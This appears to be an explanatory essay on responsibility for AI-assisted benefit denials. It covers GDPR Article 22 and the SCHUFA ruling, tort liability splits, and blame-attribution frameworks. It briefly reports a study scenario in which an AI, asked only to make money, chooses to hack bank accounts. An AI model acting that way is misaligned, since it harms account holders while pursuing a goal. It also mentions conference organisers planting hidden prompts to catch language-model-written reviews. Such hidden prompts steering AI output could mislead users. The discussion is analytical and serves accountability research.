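Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A denial of benefits would surely qualify as significant. The rule exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

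The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on credit scores from the German company SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA about her data, but it gave her only her score and a broad outline of its method, and treated the rest as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't have the details of the scoring method.

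The Court of Justice closed the gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the court noted that a poor score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

That observation concerns how well the score predicts a refusal. The matching figure for the fictional benefits office is the proportion of recommended denials that end in denial, 42 out of 50, or 84 percent. The overall information share would be a poor substitute. If the officer made all 16 overrides on recommended approvals and signed every recommended denial, the human share would still be 49 percent, even though the AI's recommendation would have determined the outcome for everyone it marked for denial.

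Even when an AI's recommendation predicts a decision, the person deciding may not have used it. The judges in Wisconsin often agreed with a formula they hadn't seen. To show that its officers reach their own conclusions, an agency would need to compare their decisions with those of officers who work without the AI.

In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, Mike (2026) reads the SCHUFA ruling alongside decisions by national courts and regulators. He concludes that Article 22 prohibits the automated decisions it covers by default, so people don't have to object before it protects them, and that human review doesn't satisfy the rule if the reviewers have no criteria for interpreting the output or no authority to depart from it. An agency could establish whether reviewers have those criteria and that authority without calculating any share.

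Mike also argues that several automated steps can together trigger Article 22. Suppose one system flags a claim as suspicious, a second moves it to a queue for quick decisions, and a third recommends denial. Removing any one step might change nothing if the other two would still have led to denial. An analyst testing for a cumulative effect should therefore remove all three at once.

The wording of Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed a reform, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that it would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note on the member states' negotiations, presents a compromise that keeps the prohibition. The Council agreed its overall position in October. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own, and none of the reform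 was law, as Rijo (2026) reported that month in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*.

Other laws use different thresholds, and different evidence suits each of them.

| Law | What triggers the duties | Evidence that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing | How often a recommended denial becomes a denial, compared with officers who have no advice |
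| EU AI Act | A listed use, unless the system poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions | Counterfactual removal |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision without "meaningful human involvement" | Planted errors and records of review |
| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | An AI output that assists a major decision and is capable of altering it | Changing the recommendation and seeing whether any rulings change |
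| California's privacy regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Whether the reviewer understands the output, considers other information and can change the decision |

The AI Act's wording comes closest to a test of what difference the AI made, but measuring that difference would probably not free the benefits agency from its duties. The Act lists systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The exemption doesn't cover a listed system that profiles people, as an AI that evaluates a claimant's finances probably does. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports a deal in May to delay the duties for listed uses until December 2027. The Council gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*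 (2026).

Colorado's wording sets a much lower threshold, because an output can be capable of altering a decision even if it rarely does. An AI that changed one ruling in 100 would meet that part of the test. Lawmakers have revisited the Act since 2024, so the original wording is useful mainly as an example of a possible threshold. California's regulations cover businesses but not state agencies, and businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from January 2027. An officer who carefully checked a very accurate AI could meet all of California's conditions for human involvement even if the officer's information share were close to zero.

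A measured share also doesn't help much once the duties apply. Mike describes a 2025 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that people must receive an intelligible explanation of an automated decision so that they can contest it. In 2022 the Swedish data-protection authority fined the bank Klarna partly because its privacy notice listed the kinds of data it used without explaining which circumstances always led to a refusal. Telling a claimant that the AI contributed 64 percent of a decision likewise doesn't explain the outcome, so it does little to help them contest it. It would be far more useful to know that the AI had counted a loan repayment as income.

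### Should each party pay for its part?

Liability for harm could follow a measured contribution more directly. In tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence, a defendant is usually liable for all of a loss or none of it. In *Partial Liability*, Kaiserman (2017) argues that defendants should instead be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss. He bases this on corrective justice, the idea that tort law exists to make people repair the losses they wrongfully cause.

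Suppose a wrongful denial costs a claimant $3,000. Both the agency and the company that supplied the AI were negligent, and a court finds that the supplier's negligence contributed 60 percent and the agency's 40 percent. Under Kaiserman's principle, the supplier owes $1,800 and the agency $1,200. This is appealing because if the agency paid the whole $3,000, it would be paying for harm that was mostly the supplier's doing.

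Moore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Anglo-American law, by contrast, normally holds each wrongdoer liable for all of a harm if each was necessary for it. The claimant could collect the full $3,000 from the agency, which could then try to recover part of it from the supplier. The difference matters most if the supplier is bankrupt, because the claimant would get only $1,200 under partial liability, whereas under full liability the agency would have to cover the rest.

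Holding the agency fully liable to the claimant seems better in this case, since the agency chose the supplier and the claimant had no say. Kaiserman's principle is more persuasive for deciding how much the agency and the supplier should each pay. Courts already do something similar when they divide liability among several wrongdoers. Moore lists the strength of the causal connection as one factor they use, along with how seriously each party was at fault.

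Even to divide a loss between wrongdoers, someone would have to choose which measure to use. In the earlier trial with denial rates of 90 and 60 percent, the AI's average degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's measure was between one third and two thirds. On a $3,000 loss, the AI's share would be between $1,000 and $2,000.

Moore also describes rules that depend on facts a measured share leaves out. Under one of them, a later human act relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability only under strict conditions. These include that the later person was more seriously culpable than someone who is merely negligent, and acted for reasons that the earlier party didn't supply. An officer who carelessly signs a faulty recommendation meets neither condition, so the supplier could not escape liability just by pointing to the signature.

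Another rule is that a defendant is not liable for a harm if the act in question made it less likely, even if the harm would not have happened without that act. In the benefits office, the AI cuts wrong rulings from 30 to 14, but suppose it also turned one claimant's right ruling into a wrong one. If the claimant sues over the decision to introduce the AI, the agency can argue that this decision made errors less likely. That argument fails in a lawsuit over the faulty recommendation itself, which made this error more likely, even though the AI made the same difference to the claimant in both cases.

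Failures to act can produce an even stranger result. Suppose an error would have come to light only if the supplier had sent a warning and the officer had read it, but the supplier sent nothing and the officer had stopped reading warnings. Neither failure made a difference alone, because the other would have let the error through anyway. According to Moore, courts mostly impose no liability in such cases, even when both parties had a duty to act. Courts could learn from a measure that handles overdetermination. It could give each party half the responsibility, which seems much fairer than letting both off.

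### When a small increase in risk brings full liability

In *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, which Luo and colleagues cite, the UK Supreme Court held an employer fully liable for asbestos exposure that had raised a worker's risk of mesothelioma to only about 1.18 times the background risk. If the extra exposure never prevented the disease, the probability that the worker would not have become ill without it is 0.18/1.18, or about 15 percent.

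The next table applies three possible rules to that case and to a wrongful denial costing $3,000. In the second case, the probability that the faulty recommendation was necessary is 33 percent, as in the earlier trial if we assume monotonicity.

| Rule | Employer's asbestos (15%) | Faulty recommendation (33%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only if the wrong was more likely than not to have been necessary | Nothing | Nothing |
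| Pay in proportion to that probability | 15% of the loss | $1,000 |
| Pay in full for materially increasing the risk | The whole loss | $3,000 |

The measurement is the same in every row, so the choice of rule determines whether the defendant pays nothing or everything. The middle row resembles Kaiserman's principle, but a 33 percent chance of having caused the whole loss is different from certainly having contributed a third of it.

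UK courts briefly used a version of the middle rule for mesothelioma. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords made negligent employers liable only in proportion to the risk each had created. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, allowing a sick worker to recover full damages from any one of the responsible employers. Full liability was therefore the rule when *Sienkiewicz* was decided.

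The employer had also broken a duty to the worker. Background asbestos in the air was probably the larger risk, but nobody had broken a duty by letting it spread, so there was no one to hold responsible for it. This supports the view that duty matters more than the size of a causal contribution.

The mesothelioma case gives weaker support for full liability over AI advice. Courts made an exception for mesothelioma because medical science couldn't establish which exposure had caused a particular person's disease. A benefits agency can run trials, keep records and ask its officers to write down a first view. The same exception would be hard to justify for an agency that could have collected better evidence. A court might reasonably hold the lack of records against the agency, but liability would then again depend on a duty.

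### Blame and the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone", which Porter and colleagues borrow. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in Elish's comparison the human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

A measured share could help an officer in this position. If officers denied nearly every claim that the AI marked for denial, and a trial showed that most of those claims would have succeeded without the mark, the agency would find it difficult to describe a wrongful denial as one person's lapse. But an officer's low share is only a partial defence, because it doesn't explain why the officer contributed so little.

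Two hypothetical officers sign everything the AI recommends. One has 90 seconds per claim and can see only the AI's summary. The other has an hour and the full file but spends the time on something else. Both have an information share of zero, but the second officer deserves more of the blame for neglecting a duty, since the first has no real chance to catch a mistake. To tell them apart, an investigator must find out what each officer knew, what they could have checked and whether they had the power to refuse.

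People also don't assign blame in proportion to causal contribution. In the hacking experiments of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants rated each party from 0 to 100. When a user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts and the AI did it, participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the user (an average rating of 24) as without the AI (22). Yet they rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI's at only 47.

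The pattern changed when the user only asked for money and the AI chose to hack. Participants then rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50. When the AI asked for money and a human chose to hack, they rated the human's blame at 94 and the AI's at 26. Participants seem to have cared about who chose the harmful act, and they were harsher when a human chose it.

The version closest to advice is probably the one where the AI told a human to hack the accounts and the human obeyed. The human scored 87 for blame and the AI scored 57. An officer who follows a faulty recommendation might also be blamed more than the AI. But the hacker knowingly committed a crime, while most officers would be making an honest mistake, so the gap in blame could be smaller in a benefits office.

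People's ratings also depended on how many other parties the story mentioned. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the researchers told some participants that the AI consisted of a language model that planned the theft and a separate tool that carried it out. The user's average blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged.

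The ratings did not have to add up to 100, so participants did not have to blame the user less when they blamed someone else. Shapley shares also change when an analyst counts one party as two, but the arithmetic requires that change. An accident report that lists every component of an AI system could therefore make the officer seem less blameworthy than a report of the same events that mentions only "the AI".

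These experiments used short fictional stories and online participants from the UK and the US. The earlier research reviewed in the same paper is mixed. People blamed automated vehicles more than the humans involved, judged humans and AI about equally in healthcare, and blamed a robot less than a person for the same decision in farming. The hacking stories are a poor basis for predicting how a jury would treat a benefits officer, but they give a good reason not to use popular intuition to check whether a causal measure is right.

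### Errors that a person would have avoided

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin propose a way to assign responsibility that depends partly on causation and partly on what each party ought to have done. They consider systems in which an AI decides alone when it is confident and otherwise passes the case to a person, which they call "flagging" it. An error is avoidable if a person working without the AI would have got the case right, and inevitable if the person would have made it too.

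| Error | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Inevitable, and the AI flagged the case | The person who decided |
| Inevitable, and the AI didn't flag it | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |

The middle row is surprising because the AI bears responsibility even though flagging the case would have made no difference. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin argue that a responsible AI should always consider asking for help, because when it decides, it can't know that the person would also fail. Responsibility in that row is therefore based on the system's failure to meet a duty, not on the difference that failure made.

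A test of the framework on chest X-rays used a strong image-recognition model in place of a doctor and a weaker one as the AI. The combined system made 73 avoidable errors, 83 inevitable errors that the AI hadn't flagged, and 2 inevitable errors that it had. Under the framework, the stand-in doctor was therefore responsible for only 2 of the 158 errors, although it would have made 85 of them working alone.

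They also give the whole system a degree of blameworthiness, which is how much more likely an error is with the system than with a person working alone. They reduce this figure if the system saves money or time. The reduction may suit an agency deciding whether a cheaper system is worth its mistakes. It is much less suitable for compensating someone harmed by one of those mistakes, since that person didn't benefit from the agency's savings.

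The benefits office is a difficult test for the framework because the officer rules on every claim, as if the AI had flagged them all. Of the officer's 14 errors in the earlier breakdown, 5 were on claims that both the officer and the AI got wrong from the start. On another 5, the officer started out wrong and rejected the AI's right answer. If the officer would have stuck with their first view when deciding alone, these 10 errors were inevitable, and the framework holds the officer responsible for them. The other 4 were avoidable, because the officer started out right and followed the AI's bad advice.

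Blaming the officer for rejecting good advice is reasonable. But on the 5 claims where both were wrong, the officer takes all the responsibility only because the office requires a signature. If the AI had issued those rulings alone, the AI and the designer of the flagging would have been responsible for the same errors. An agency could therefore shift the blame to its officers by making them sign everything, even if no ruling changed, which would create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

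The framework has the opposite problem with the avoidable errors. Take the housing-support claim that the officer planned to approve until the AI pointed out monthly deposits of $450. Suppose the deposits were loan repayments from the claimant's brother, which the rules don't count as income, and a letter in the file explained this. The officer denied the claim four minutes after reading the AI's remark, without opening the letter.

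Working alone, the officer would have approved the claim, so the error was avoidable, and the framework assigns it to the AI and the designer of the flagging. But the flagging worked, because the claim reached a person. The error happened because the AI gave misleading advice and the officer didn't check it. The officer surely bears some responsibility if reading the letter was part of the job and there was time to do it. If the agency allowed only five minutes for a 140-page file, more of the responsibility belongs to the agency.

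Qi, Schölkopf and Jin designed their categories for an AI that decides alone unless it asks for help, so the categories fit an AI adviser badly. Their distinction between avoidable and inevitable errors is still useful for advice, but an agency that used it would also need to ask whether the person had a fair chance to notice that the advice was wrong.

### Who stands behind the judgment?

A person can also be responsible for a judgment that came almost entirely from an AI, if they have made it their own. Ye argues that the serious problem in AI-assisted work is "unowned judgment", a judgment that affects other people but that no person or institution is prepared to answer for. Tracing a judgment's origin doesn't show whether anyone has taken responsibility for it.

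In Ye's example of peer review, reviewers may legitimately use a criticism that a model wrote if they have assessed it independently, agree with it and can defend it. In 2026 the organisers of ICML, a machine-learning conference, used hidden prompts to find reviews that appeared to break a ban on language models, and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Ye points out that detecting a model's involvement does little to show which judgments the reviewers had delegated or whether they could have defended them.

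The same distinction applies to the benefits office. Suppose the AI finds a reason for denial that the officer had missed, and the officer reads the rule, checks the bank statement and agrees. The AI would have a large share in this denial under every earlier measure based on the source of the reason, and removing the AI might reverse the decision. But the officer can explain the ruling to the claimant and correct it if it is wrong. A second officer who had planned from the start to deny the claim, on a hunch they couldn't explain, would have a larger causal share but a weaker claim to own the judgment.

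Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints" for the decisions that matter most. At each one, a named person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to a challenge and take responsibility for correcting mistakes. In a benefits office, the checkpoints might cover whether a payment counts as income, whether a hardship exemption applies and whether to deny the claim. The agency would not need a record of every prompt and edit.

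Checkpoints seem a better basis for accountability than a measured share, but they could easily become a formality. An officer with 90 seconds per claim might tick a box marked "I understand and endorse this ruling" and so accept blame for a ruling they had no time to understand. The AI could also write the explanation for them. Ye's position paper doesn't test the idea, but an agency could do so by asking officers to explain a random sample of denials aloud, without the AI, and to answer an objection that wasn't covered in the AI's draft.

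Ye also recommends protecting people who disclose how they used AI. In a study of Chinese newsrooms that Ye describes, journalists often hid their use of AI from colleagues because they feared seeming lazy or careless. If an agency reduced officers' credit according to the AI's measured share, officers would also have a reason to hide their use of AI, and the agency's measurements would become less accurate.

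### Who takes the AI's share?

An AI can't pay compensation or answer for a wrong, so someone else has to bear any share of blame or liability that a measure assigns to it. The main candidates are the developer that built the system, the agency that deployed it and the officer who used it. If nobody takes on the AI's share, the claimant isn't fully compensated. For example, if the AI's share of a wrongful denial is 60 percent and each party pays only for its own part, a claimant who lost $3,000 would recover $1,200.

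The size of the AI's share doesn't show who should be held responsible for it. Suppose the AI wrongly recommends denial because it applies an outdated income limit. The developer may have failed to update the rule, the agency may have received the update but not installed it, or the officer may have selected last year's rules from a menu. The AI's recommendation and its effect on the officer could be the same in all three cases, so every measure would give the AI the same share. An investigator has to find out why the recommendation was wrong and whose job it was to prevent the error.

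More than one party may have failed. If the developer sent the update late and the agency then took a month to install it, they could agree to split the cost, and a causal measure might help them decide each share. They could also set the split in advance by contract. The claimant never signed that contract, so it should not reduce what the agency owes for a wrongful denial.
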